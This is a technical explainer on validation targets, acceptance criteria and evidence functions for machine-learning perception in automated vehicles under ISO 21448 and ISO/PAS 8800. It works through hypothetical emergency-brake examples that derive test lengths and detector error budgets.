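# Validation targets and evidence functions in the safety argument for a machine-learning component

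## What the standards ask for and the terms they use

Cars that brake or steer by themselves use trained neural networks to find pedestrians and other obstacles in camera images. Such a network can miss a person even when the camera image is clean, the processor makes no arithmetic errors and the software matches its design. For example, it may fail to detect a man carrying a sheet of plywood across the road because hardly anyone in its training images looked like that. Safety engineering for machine learning in vehicles deals largely with misses of this kind. A developer has to state how much risk from them is acceptable, then argue from tests on a limited number of inputs that the product stays within that risk on untested inputs.

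### Faults and insufficiencies

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different sources of risk. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning the risk that comes from malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in memory or a bug in the code. It assumes that the function is safe as intended. ISO 21448, published as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers functions that can cause harm with no fault present, as in the example of the man with the plywood. Engineers call this subject SOTIF, after the title. One detector can fall under both standards, and a separate cybersecurity standard covers attacks through security holes. ISO's table of hazard causes and their corresponding standards has a separate row for the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, which it assigns to ISO 21448.

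ISO 26262 has a well-tried method for software that does not carry over to trained networks. The developer grades each hazard, and the grade determines which design rules and checks the code must go through, such as an analysis that rules out division by zero. The standard sets no failure rate for code. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts such methods for the platforms that train and run a network, but finds them poorly suited to catching the performance limits of the trained model itself, which can overlook a man behind plywood even if the code never divides by zero.

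In December 2024, ISO published a fuller treatment of AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is less settled than a full standard; ISO 21448 itself began as one in 2019. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI elements and extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for them, a life cycle for datasets and a testing strategy. It also covers the assurance argument, the structured claims, reasons and evidence that a developer offers to show that a system is acceptably safe. It does not cover hazard analysis, which remains at the vehicle level. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that AI applications vary too widely, and the field moves too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. The document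 therefore gives developers principles for building an argument for each project, without setting general target failure rates.

The guidance is still changing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. A catalogue entry dated February 2026 lists ISO/PAS 8800 at stage 90.92, ISO's code for a document due for revision.

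### ISO 21448 from hazard to release

The standard explains hazardous behaviour by the vehicle as the result of a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition occurring together. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming of specification or performance that a triggering condition can expose. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, where a scenario is a sequence of traffic scenes over time. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the brake's weak perception. The specification can also be insufficient. If it omits a rare road sign, the system cannot handle that sign properly, however well the engineers implemented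 the specification.

Under Clause 6, the developer identifies and evaluates the hazards and sets criteria for the risk that may remain. Under Clause 7, the developer looks for causes, which are possible insufficiencies and the conditions that would expose them. If the risk is too high, Clause 8 covers changing the function by modifying the system, restricting what it does, or handing control back to the driver. Clause 9 covers the verification and validation strategy. Clause 10 covers testing in known hazardous scenarios, which the developer can rebuild on a track or in simulation, and Clause 11 covers testing for unknown ones, which testers can only hope to encounter. Under Clause 12, the developer weighs the results and recommends for or against release, and under Clause 13, the developer monitors the product in the field.

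Developers can test a known scenario repeatedly, counting the failures before and after they fix the function. They cannot repeat unknown scenarios, so they have to estimate the remaining risk from how few problems have turned up. A low average risk is not enough if a known scenario is still dangerous. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) report in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that Clause 7 requires both that the residual risk lie below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

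In the same paper, Putze and colleagues found that the binding sentences in Clauses 6, 7 and 9, those with "shall", appear only in the short statements of objectives and are quite abstract. None of these clauses requires a developer to quantify risk. Burton writes that the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria, but ISO's definition also allows qualitative ones. The standard's examples mostly promote numerical criteria. A developer who adopts a numerical limit on harm then has to estimate the residual risk numerically too.

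Putze and colleagues also found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour". The definitions of triggering condition and functional insufficiency both depend on the term, and the diagrams in ISO 21448 explain it using those same two terms. To avoid this circularity, they propose calling behaviour hazardous if it can lead to a hazard, with "hazard" taken in the general sense of a potential source of harm. The term is best understood this way in what follows.

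### How the standard enters type approval

An ISO standard is not binding by itself, but it gains force when the rules for type approval, the official clearance that a model needs before sale, refer to it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, does this indirectly. According to Putze and colleagues, it requires auditors and assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. The German ordinance on vehicles with autonomous driving functions, the AFGBV, goes further. It requires a safety assessment that reflects the state of the art, and Putze and colleagues read it as accepting compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient. A manufacturer could in principle use another method, but it would have to persuade the authority that the method was as good.

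Newer UN rules extend well beyond lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. It voted on two identical texts because two international agreements with different members govern the field. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers will have to run audited safety processes over the whole life of the system, test by credible methods, monitor performance continuously and provide evidence that the system "poses no unreasonable risk", a phrase close to the wording of ISO 21448. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The sources disagree on when the rules take effect. WAM gave roughly one month from adoption,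 while the secretary of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The secretary's date is probably more reliable because it comes from a named official.

These rules leave many decisions to the developer. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. (A safety case is the assurance argument with its supporting documents.) An authority working this way has to judge whether the manufacturer chose sensible values, measured them properly and drew the right conclusion, because it has no simple score to check.

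### Acceptance criterion and validation target

Most of that reasoning relies on two terms from ISO 21448. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and the developer sets it for the vehicle. One of ISO's examples is an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics, though a criterion can have other rationales. A validation target (VT) is a value that the developer uses to argue that an acceptance criterion is met, such as a given number of hours in an endurance run without hazardous behaviour.

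The criterion concerns what will happen on public roads over years of use, which nobody can observe before launch, while the target concerns a test that a team can run beforehand. By chance, a vehicle that would cause too many accidents may pass its endurance run, or one that is safe enough may fail it. The claim about safety on the road is therefore always an inference from the test result, and that inference can be weak.

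Some writers on machine-learning safety treat "acceptance criterion" and "validation target" as synonyms. A product that reaches its target is then acceptable by definition, and nobody has to ask whether reaching the target is evidence that the product is acceptable. *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022) distinguishes the terms but treats the target more narrowly than ISO does, as the amount of testing, in hours or representative miles, needed to ensure that the criteria are met. ISO's definition allows any value that supports the argument, such as a detection rate on a set of images or a measure of how well the detector copes with glare. ISO also notes that a single criterion may need several targets. The wider definition is necessary for machine learning because driving hours alone reveal little about why a network fails.

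### The safety contract

An accident rate is a poor yardstick for a detector. Detectors do not have accidents; they receive images and return boxes, and the rest of the vehicle decides what to do with them. The developer therefore needs a statement of what the component owes to the vehicle, and under what circumstances. This is the safety contract: the guarantees a component must keep whenever stated assumptions about its inputs hold. Burton writes it as a formula, here with slightly simpler symbols:

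for all i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

I is the set of all possible inputs, and i is any one of them. A(i) is true if i satisfies the assumptions. M(i) is the component's output for i, and G(i, M(i)) is true if that output meets the guarantees. The arrow means "implies". M includes both the neural network and the processing that follows it, so the contract can still hold if the network misses a pedestrian but a plausibility check on its output corrects the error.

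Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement that is too loose. A usable G has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden behind a parked car the person must still be detectable, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Guarantees may also concern robustness, so that a little sensor noise does not change the answer, or the calibration of confidence scores. About 80% of the detections that a calibrated model scores at 0.8 should be correct.

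The assumptions limit the promise, and they can limit it too much. If A includes a minimum visibility and fog reduces visibility below it, missing a pedestrian does not breach the contract, even though the pedestrian is still in danger. Broadly, the assumptions have to fit the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers designed the vehicle to operate, and something has to ensure that they hold while the vehicle is driving. Burton says that this needs separate arguments and leaves them aside.

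Nobody can check the contract for every possible input. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels with 256 levels per channel can take 256 to the power of 6,220,800 different forms, a number with about 15 million digits. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera will record, but nobody has a list of the rest. Each test also needs a judgement on whether the output was right, and Burton observes that a complete specification of correct outputs is unachievable for all but the most trivial applications. A tester cannot try one image from each group of similar ones and assume the others behave alike, because a small change in the picture can change a network's output. The developer therefore relies on induction, inferring from evidence about the component's design and performance that the contract holds well enough.

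A single miss anywhere in I breaks the contract as written, so Burton relaxes it to a probability. The component acceptance criterion (AC) is the lowest tolerable probability that the machine-learning component keeps its guarantees over its operating inputs. This probability weights each input by how often it occurs in real operation within the ODD, which is called the operating distribution. Burton admits that nobody can characterise this distribution perfectly for something as complex as autonomous driving. Any failure rate that a developer measures is therefore an approximation of the rate on the road, even before sampling error.

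### One piece of evidence

Since the developer cannot compute that probability directly, the argument has to rest on things that a team can measure. Burton gives a general pattern for a single piece of such evidence. The sample set (S) consists of the inputs, drawn from those that satisfy the assumptions, on which the developer evaluates the component. The evidence function (E) is a rule that turns a sample set and a component into a value to compare with a validation target. The evidence counts in favour of the component if

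E(S, M) ≥ VT

In the simplest case, E is a pass rate. The team runs the detector on every image in S, divides the number of images on which it met its guarantees by the total, and compares the result with the target. E can also measure robustness or how closely the confidence scores match actual results. Higher values of E must be better for the inequality to work, so a developer who measures a failure rate has to convert it, for instance by subtracting it from one.

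Burton takes both the contract and the evidence formula from earlier work. The idea behind the pattern goes back to Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018) and to Burton and co-authors (2019).

His full version of the formula puts the condition on the sample in front of the inequality:

S ⊆ I ∧ ∀j ∈ S. A(j) ⇒ E(S, M) ≥ VT

In words: if S is part of I and every input j in S satisfies the assumptions, then the evidence function reaches its target. Taken literally, this has a hole in it. An implication is true whenever the part before the arrow is false. Say the contract assumes daylight, and one night scene has slipped into a test set of 10,000 images. It is then false that every input in S satisfies A, so the whole formula is true whatever E returns, even if the detector missed every pedestrian in the set. Burton plainly does not intend this, because his text limits the sample to inputs that fulfil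 the assumptions. The cure is to demand both things outright:

S ⊆ {i ∈ I : A(i)} and E(S, M) ≥ VT

Now a stray night scene makes the evidence invalid, as it should.

The repaired formula still places no condition on how S is sampled. Ten thousand pictures of one pedestrian crossing an empty car park at noon might all satisfy the assumptions, and a mediocre detector could score perfectly on them. Burton adds in his text, but not in the formula, that the inputs should represent the input space and be capable of revealing failures. Failures of trained networks cluster around particular triggering conditions, which a carelessly chosen sample can miss altogether. If every input were equally likely to cause a failure, a large enough sample would suffice.

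A pass rate alone also doesn't show how far chance could have moved it. Statisticians handle this with a bound, such as a statement that the true failure rate is no higher than some value. The confidence level (γ) is how often the method used to calculate the bound gives a correct one. With γ at 95%, a team that repeated the test many times on fresh samples would get a correct bound at least about 95% of the time, though any particular bound may still be wrong. The calculation depends on the independent unit, which is what counts as one separate draw in a statistical test. A camera that records 25 frames a second yields 1,000 frames in 40 seconds, but they show much the same street and people. For most purposes, those frames are one recorded sequence and count as one draw. A developer who counts them as 1,000 draws will claim far more certainty than the data support.

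Some evidence concerns the checks around the network rather than the network's own hit rate. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a class of component errors that a run-time check catches. If a comparison with radar catches 90 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera network misses, its coverage for that class of error is 90%. Coverage matters because M in the contract includes such checks, but it is estimated from a sample, and a check that works well on ordinary misses may do much worse on unusual ones.

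## Deriving a validation target from an acceptance criterion for the vehicle

If an emergency brake stops a car for no reason, the car can be hit from behind. Before a developer can work out how long to test for false braking, it has to decide what rate of resulting injuries is acceptable. ISO 21448 does not specify this rate, but it names four rationales that can justify one.

### Four rationales for acceptable risk

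GAMAB, short for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), compares the new system with an existing one. The acceptance criterion is either the accident rate of a comparable established system or the criterion its makers had to meet. This works for the next version of an emergency brake but is less useful for a driverless taxi, which has no technical predecessor.

A positive risk balance (PRB) usually compares the system with human drivers. The developer either finds how often human drivers cause the harm in question and requires the vehicle to cause it less often, or shows that the system prevents more harm than it adds. The balance can be positive even if some road users are at greater risk, as when a system saves ten car occupants and kills three extra cyclists. This is one reason the standard also covers the risk to specific road users.

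Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the deaths a technology may add to a small fraction of the death rate in the age group least likely to die. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 10,000 people in that group die each year and the permitted fraction is one-twentieth. The system may then add one death per 100,000 people a year. For someone who spends 500 hours a year in the vehicle, that is 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

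ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires the developer to keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure would far outweigh its safety benefit. The resulting rate is the risk that remains, so it is known only after all reasonable measures have been taken. ALARP also needs a separate upper limit on risk, because the best practicable detector may still be too dangerous to sell.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) identifies only one other rationale, "Effectively No Fleet Incidents", and describes all of these rationales as quantitative. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) states that the four in the standard rest on qualitative or quantitative thresholds and ensure a residual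 risk no greater than that of a competent human driver or the incumbent system. GAMAB and a positive risk balance do ensure this, but ALARP does not.

The standard accepts qualitative criteria, contrary to Burton's reading, so a developer may also do without an accident rate. One example from ISO compares an unwanted correction by a lane-keeping assistant with a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle. Burton needs numbers because the component criterion in his own method is a probability.

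The standard requires a criterion only for hazards that remain after a coarse screening in Clause 6. A hazard needs no criterion if the developer can document that people can generally control the situation or that it is generally harmless. Rear-end collisions after false braking are neither generally controllable nor generally harmless, so false braking needs a criterion. ISO 26262 grades severity, exposure and controllability on several levels, whereas this screening omits exposure and reduces the other two to yes or no. Putze and colleagues think this could count as a step backwards and complain that the standard gives no reason for it.

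### From tolerable harm to tolerable false braking

Suppose the developer has chosen a number, A_H, for the highest acceptable rate of some harm H. Testing for H directly would mean driving until people got hurt, or for long enough without an injury to show that injuries are rare. Annex C.2 of ISO 21448, which gives guidance and imposes no requirements, moves the target to an earlier and more frequent event. It treats harm as the end of a chain:

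A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, here false braking. P(E|HB) is the probability that a false braking happens in circumstances where it could hurt someone, such as with another car close behind. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody manages to control the situation, so C stands for a loss of control, despite the letter. P(S|C) is the probability that the uncontrolled situation ends in harm of the severity that the criterion covers. The annex assumes that the developer knows the three probabilities from field data. Solving for the rate gives the most false braking that the criterion can tolerate:

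R_HB = A_H / (P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C))

In a hypothetical example, the developer of an emergency braking system accepts 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour of driving from false braking. A car is close behind in 5% of false brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions cause a serious injury. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, so one false braking in 20,000 causes a serious injury. The tolerable rate of false braking is therefore 10⁻⁸ / (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one every 5,000 hours.

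The tolerable rate of false braking is 20,000 times the tolerable rate of injury. This factor comes entirely from the three probabilities, so an error in any of them shifts the target by the same factor. If the following driver fails to react in time in 20% of cases rather than 10%, the tolerable rate of false braking halves.

### From a tolerable rate to hours of driving

A test drive can only estimate a rate, since a vehicle that brakes falsely once in 5,000 hours on average may do so twice in the first week or not at all for a year. The annex accounts for this variation with a Poisson model, which is standard for events that occur independently at a constant average rate.

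Let R be the vehicle's true rate of false braking. If t hours of driving are split into n short slices, each slice has a probability Rt/n of a false braking. The probability that every slice passes without one is (1 − Rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−Rt) as the slices get shorter. A vehicle exactly at the tolerable rate R_HB therefore completes τ hours without a false braking with probability e^(−R_HB·τ), and a vehicle with a higher rate is less likely to do so.

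The developer wants this lucky pass to be rare. At confidence level γ, its probability must be no more than 1 − γ:

e^(−R_HB·τ) ≤ 1 − γ

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the shortest test that will do:

τ = −ln(1 − γ) / R_HB

For the hypothetical brake at γ = 95%, −ln(0.05) is about 2.996, and dividing by 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour gives about 14,980 hours of driving without a false braking. Twenty cars driving ten hours a day could finish in 75 days. If the developer had skipped the chain and tested directly against the injury rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same formula would have given about 300 million hours, which would take those twenty cars about 4,100 years.

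ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the current standard, gives the same formula but reverses the conclusion. It says that a run without incidents shows an incident rate "greater than or equal to" the target, when such a run supports a rate no higher than the target.

The correct version limits how often a vehicle at or above the tolerable rate would pass the test, but it is easily misread as a 95% probability that this particular vehicle is below that rate. To claim that probability, the developer has to assume how plausible each possible rate was before the test. If the developer treats all rates as equally plausible, Bayesian statistics, which updates such assumptions with data, gives the same number of hours. The formula in the standard comes from a 1997 Bayesian paper on software testing by Littlewood and Wright.

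The test is also hard on good vehicles. One that brakes falsely at half the tolerable rate completes the 14,980 hours cleanly only 22% of the time. A developer can make failure less likely by allowing a few events and driving further. Betschinske and colleagues give the general condition, in which X is the number of events in the test and k the number allowed:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ e^(−λ) λⁱ / i! ≤ 1 − γ, summed over i from 0 to k, with λ = R_HB · τ

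For the invented brake, it gives these values.

| False brakings allowed | Test length at γ = 95% | Chance that a vehicle with a tenth of the tolerable rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,980 hours | 74% |
| 1 | 23,720 hours | 92% |
| 2 | 31,480 hours | 97% |

The developer has to choose k, the number of false brakings the test allows, before the test starts. If a false braking occurs in a test that allows none, extending the test until the results improve, or restarting it with the same vehicle, gives a poor vehicle more chances to pass. A braking system whose false-braking rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts.

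### The mileage problem

The formula gives a target that is much harder to meet when the criterion concerns deaths and the developer has no chain of probabilities to relax it. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock gave the best-known version of this problem when they asked how many miles of driving would demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's reliability. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a round figure close to the American rate. To show at γ = 95% that a vehicle is no worse, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 30 miles per hour would need more than eleven years. By then the developer would have replaced the software many times, and the miles driven on old versions would not automatically count for the new one.

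Betschinske and colleagues cite that paper when they conclude that targets derived in this way are not feasible at higher levels of automation. A 2024 draft of ISO's specification for automated driving systems suggested that a system that drives itself but can ask a human to take over needs about as much road testing as one that a driver supervises throughout. That amount of testing is achievable, but it does not come from the formula. A developer who follows the draft needs another argument for the risk that this testing does not cover.

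### The emergency brake in the standard's annexes

Annexes C.2 and C.3 of ISO 21448 contain a worked example for an emergency brake, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstructed as a baseline for judging ways to reduce testing. The acceptance criterion is that the brake must not cause false braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The standard does not specify which rationale this follows, but Betschinske and colleagues interpret it as a positive risk balance, since a system built to prevent rear-end collisions should not cause more of them than it could prevent.

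The benchmark comes from traffic statistics:

B = M / A

M is the distance that all vehicles cover in a year, A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year, and B is the average distance between collisions. For a cautious estimate, the developer takes the upper bound for M and the lower bound for A, which makes B as long as the data allow. A safety factor greater than 1 lengthens B further. A second factor, smaller than 1, corrects for recorded collisions that followed justified braking by a human driver.

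If vehicles travel 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 collisions a year (invented round figures), B is 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2, with no other correction, allows one false braking per 4 million kilometres. To demonstrate this rate at γ = 95%, the brake has to cover about 12 million kilometres without a false braking.

This baseline counts every false braking as a collision, which overstates the harm the emergency brake causes. It also overstates the brake's benefit by assuming that it prevents every rear-end collision, which no emergency brake can do. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor to correct for this second assumption.

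In 2019, ISO had used a simulation to relax the assumption that every false braking causes a collision. Two cars follow each other at the same speed on a straight road. The first car brakes at up to 0.9 g for no reason, and the driver behind reacts. The simulation repeatedly draws the gap and the reaction time from known distributions and calculates the share of false brakings that end in a collision at each speed. Multiplying the required distance by this share gives the new target, so if one false braking in ten leads to a collision, a tenth of the distance is enough. The example counts only brakings longer than 340 milliseconds that an attentive driver would see no need for. The simulated share roughly corresponds to P(E|HB) and P(C|E) in the newer formula.

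Both editions let the developer choose the confidence level. ISO noted in 2019 that a conservative enough collision model might need no further statistical allowance, and that at γ = 63% the formula gives τ = 1/λ, where λ is the target rate. At that level, the developer drives only the average distance between events at the target rate, and a brake with exactly that rate passes 37% of the time. For the invented brake, this would cut the test from 14,980 hours to about 5,000. Betschinske and colleagues give the level used in the standard as 67% and say that raising it to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6. That factor is correct for 63%, but for 67% it would be about 4.2, so the 67% is probably a mistake.

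The calculation also depends on the Poisson model, which requires that two events never coincide, that the expected number of events grows in proportion to the distance, and that one event does not make another more or less likely. False braking by a trained detector can easily violate these conditions. If the detector misclassifies one type of steel gantry as a stopped lorry, a test car that passes such a gantry every morning may brake falsely every morning, while another covers a million kilometres elsewhere without braking falsely. A clean record on roads without gantries is then no evidence about roads that have them, however long the record is. The formula does not check whether the testing covers the relevant scenarios, known and unknown, but Betschinske and colleagues accept the step from criterion to distance only if it does, for instance through careful route design.

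### Three objections to the chain of probabilities

Putze and colleagues raise three objections to the equation in Annex C.2. The first is that its conditional probabilities omit relevant conditions. P(S|C) is the probability of severe harm given a loss of control, but severity can also depend on what the vehicle did and where. The correct term is P(S|C,E,HB), and P(C|E) should likewise be P(C|E,HB). The equation still holds if "loss of control" is defined as only a loss of control that follows a false braking with a car close behind, but the data must then match that definition. If 1% of all rear-end collisions cause serious injury but 3% of those after a false emergency stop do, a developer who uses the general figure will drive 14,980 hours instead of the required 44,940 or so.

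The equation also covers only one hazardous behaviour, while most harms have several causes. A brake can also cause a rear-end collision by releasing too late after a justified stop. If each behaviour is allowed the full 10⁻⁸ per hour, the two together may cause harm at twice the acceptable rate. Splitting the allowance equally halves the tolerable rate of false braking and doubles the test length to about 29,960 hours.

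Their remaining objection is that the annex treats the three probabilities as facts about traffic that hold for any system, whereas an automated driving system partly determines the traffic it meets. Putze and colleagues use the example of ice plates falling from the roof of a truck. A vehicle that tends to take motorways, or is allowed to drive itself only in traffic jams, will have a truck in front of it more often than other cars do. Field data from ordinary cars would then give the wrong probability of exposure.

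Their repair starts from the triggering condition and adds up every known route to the harm:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event, a moment when the hazard meets circumstances in which it can cause harm. The sum runs over every known combination of the three. It gives an upper bound because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. A longer version adds a factor for severity. If the combinations overlap so much that the bound becomes too loose, the developer can subtract the overlaps, but this requires estimating more terms.

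In the ice-plate example, the same injury can happen in two ways. The vehicle may fail to detect the load on the truck ahead properly and follow too closely, or it may swerve badly when the ice is already falling. A target for only one of these behaviours would miss part of the risk.

The sum can change whether the invented emergency brake is acceptable. Suppose certain gantries and low sun can both trigger false braking. The brake encounters such a gantry 0.1 times per hour and brakes at one in 1,000 of them, which makes 10⁻⁴ false brakings per hour. It encounters triggering low sun 0.02 times per hour and brakes in one case in 500, which adds 4 × 10⁻⁵. The total of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ is below the tolerable 2 × 10⁻⁴. But low sun coincides with the rush hour, when a car is close behind in 20% of cases instead of 5%. The gantries then contribute 5 × 10⁻⁹ serious injuries per hour and the sun 8 × 10⁻⁹.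 Together they cause 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour, which breaches the acceptance criterion even though the brake meets its validation target.

The repair requires more evidence. Every probability in the sum depends on the system, so each needs its own evidence or a reason why the developer can do without it. Putze and colleagues do not fully explain how to obtain these probabilities. They also assume that harm arises only through combinations that the developer has identified. The sum leaves out unknown triggering conditions, even though these may cause many accidents. It therefore bounds only the risk from known causes, and the endurance run remains the main check on the risk from unknown ones.

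Betschinske and colleagues accept the criticism but still rate the Annex C.2 method as ready to use, provided the developer checks the dependencies. They add that the method attaches no confidence level to the individual probabilities. In the invented example, the 95% confidence level accounts for chance in the test drive but not for errors in the 5%, 10% and 1% used to set the drive's length. Using cautious upper bounds for those three probabilities would strengthen the argument but require a longer test.

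### Ways to shorten the road test

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including the chain of probabilities. They work at the Technical University of Darmstadt and at the supplier Continental, which funded the research and would gain from cheaper tests. For each method, they asked whether one can calculate the saving, what threatens the method's validity, what is missing before a developer could use it, and how much a tester must know about the system's internals. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. They found that every method had serious shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on public roads.

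Some methods change only the statistics. The simplest is to accept a lower confidence level, though Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that recommends this. It reduces the test driving required, but lets more vehicles pass that don't meet the acceptance criterion.

Bayesian statistics can also shorten the test, depending on the prior belief. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice, gives more weight to very low failure rates. For the invented brake, it would cut the failure-free run from 14,980 hours to about 9,600. The 5,380-hour reduction comes from the choice of prior, not from extra evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until the field agrees on how to turn experience with earlier systems into a better one. Such experience may transfer poorly, because a small change to the software can greatly change its behaviour.

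Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester check results as they come in and stop once they clearly favour one of two chosen failure rates. A single false braking does not force a restart, but the method rarely shortens the minimum run without false braking. To shorten it at 99% confidence, the developer would have to accept at least a 92% chance of rejecting a vehicle that has the better of the two rates. Betschinske and colleagues also criticise a published proposal that compares a barely acceptable rate with a worse one. The proposal needs less driving, but it no longer limits the chance that an unacceptable vehicle passes.

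Other methods use an event that happens more often than the hazardous behaviour. An emergency braking system may wrongly predict a collision many times for each time it brakes. The rate of false braking is the rate of false predictions multiplied by the probability that a false prediction leads to braking. ISO 21448 describes this kind of split in Annex C.6, and a developer can test the two parts separately. The chance that either result is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of error, so two results at 97.5% confidence give at least 95% confidence overall.

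The saving can disappear when the developer also has to show how rarely a false prediction leads to braking. If no more than one false prediction in 50 makes the hypothetical brake act, the tolerable rate of false predictions is 0.01 per hour, and about 370 hours without one would demonstrate that rate at 97.5% confidence. But demonstrating the one-in-50 limit by the same formula, counted in predictions instead of hours, takes about 184 false predictions with no braking. At the tolerable rate, collecting them on the road would take 18,400 hours, longer than the original test. Betschinske and colleagues propose obtaining the false predictions by replaying recordings from earlier vehicles. The developer must then show that the old recordings provoke the same kinds of false prediction as the new vehicle would meet, and no established method exists for showing this.

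Extreme value analysis uses near misses. The tester measures how close the vehicle came to a collision or a false braking, fits a statistical distribution to the most extreme values, and extrapolates to the event itself. Åsljung and co-workers applied the method to ordinary driving data and obtained collision estimates that agreed with traffic statistics, with far less driving than a standard test needs. But the results depended heavily on the measure of closeness, and nobody has settled how to choose one. Betschinske and colleagues consider this method and the split into precursors particularly worth pursuing, because the developer also learns something from both about why the system fails.

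Redundancy can relax the targets for individual parts if the vehicle would do something dangerous only when two independent channels both failed. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses, but only if they share no weakness. Betschinske and colleagues think that a fully independent second channel is usually neither affordable nor desirable for a function as complex as emergency braking.

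Developers can also choose more demanding routes to find failures sooner, then correct the result for how rare those conditions are in normal traffic. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had made this correction for road tests. Developers can, however, safely leave out driving in which the system is certain to be inactive. For example, hours on a fast motorway add no evidence about an emergency brake that switches off above 80 km/h.

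The last two methods replace some of the driving. Replaying old sensor recordings through new software works while the hardware stays the same, but a different camera or mounting position changes the images. One supplier claimed in a 2021 press release that it could convert old recordings to match new sensors, but Betschinske and colleagues could find no published details. Scenario-based testing estimates how often each traffic situation occurs, simulates the vehicle's response and adds up the expected failures. Many researchers expect it to shape the future of safety validation, but there is still no agreed threshold for how many situations are enough. It also assumes that behaviour changes smoothly between the values tested, which is not always true. Estimates of how often situations occur and whether the list is complete come largely from driving data, so Betschinske and colleagues expect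 the method to still depend partly on road testing even if the other problems are solved.

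## Setting the target for the machine-learning component

The limit of one false braking event every 5,000 hours applies to the whole car, but the team that trains the camera detector can only count the objects the detector reports. The developer therefore has to work out how many false objects the detector may report before the car brakes too often.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that published safety arguments tend to leave this step out. One template they reviewed contains sample claims that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the 87% affects the number of crashes.

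### From false braking to false objects

To make the connection, the developer has to know which detector errors can cause false braking, how long an error must last to do so, and how many of these errors the rest of the car filters out.

Many perception errors have no effect on the car. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF means mean time between failures), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) count a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the decision of the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The error must either trigger an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or prevent a necessary one. A false object in the next lane may do neither. Errors in distance and speed can matter too. If the detector reports another car as closer or slower than it is, the planner may brake unnecessarily. If it reports that car as farther away or faster, the effect resembles a missed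 detection.

Suppose the invented emergency brake acts only on objects in its path that the camera reports in ten frames in a row, which takes one second at ten frames a second. A false object that lasts this long is a persistent false object. Before the car brakes, a radar check looks for the same object and vetoes 90% of the persistent false ones. The other 10% cause false braking. The camera detector may therefore produce persistent false objects at a rate of at most

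2 × 10⁻⁴ / (1 − 0.9) = 2 × 10⁻³ per hour

or one every 500 hours.

This calculation gives the camera the whole allowance for false braking. If the developer reserves a quarter of it for mistakes by the radar and the planner, the camera's limit falls to 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour. The limit also assumes that the radar check vetoes 90% of false objects. If the check vetoes only 80%, the limit halves. The developer needs separate evidence that the 90% holds for the false objects this camera produces. A steel gantry that the camera misclassifies as a stopped lorry also reflects radar, so the radar may confirm the mistake.

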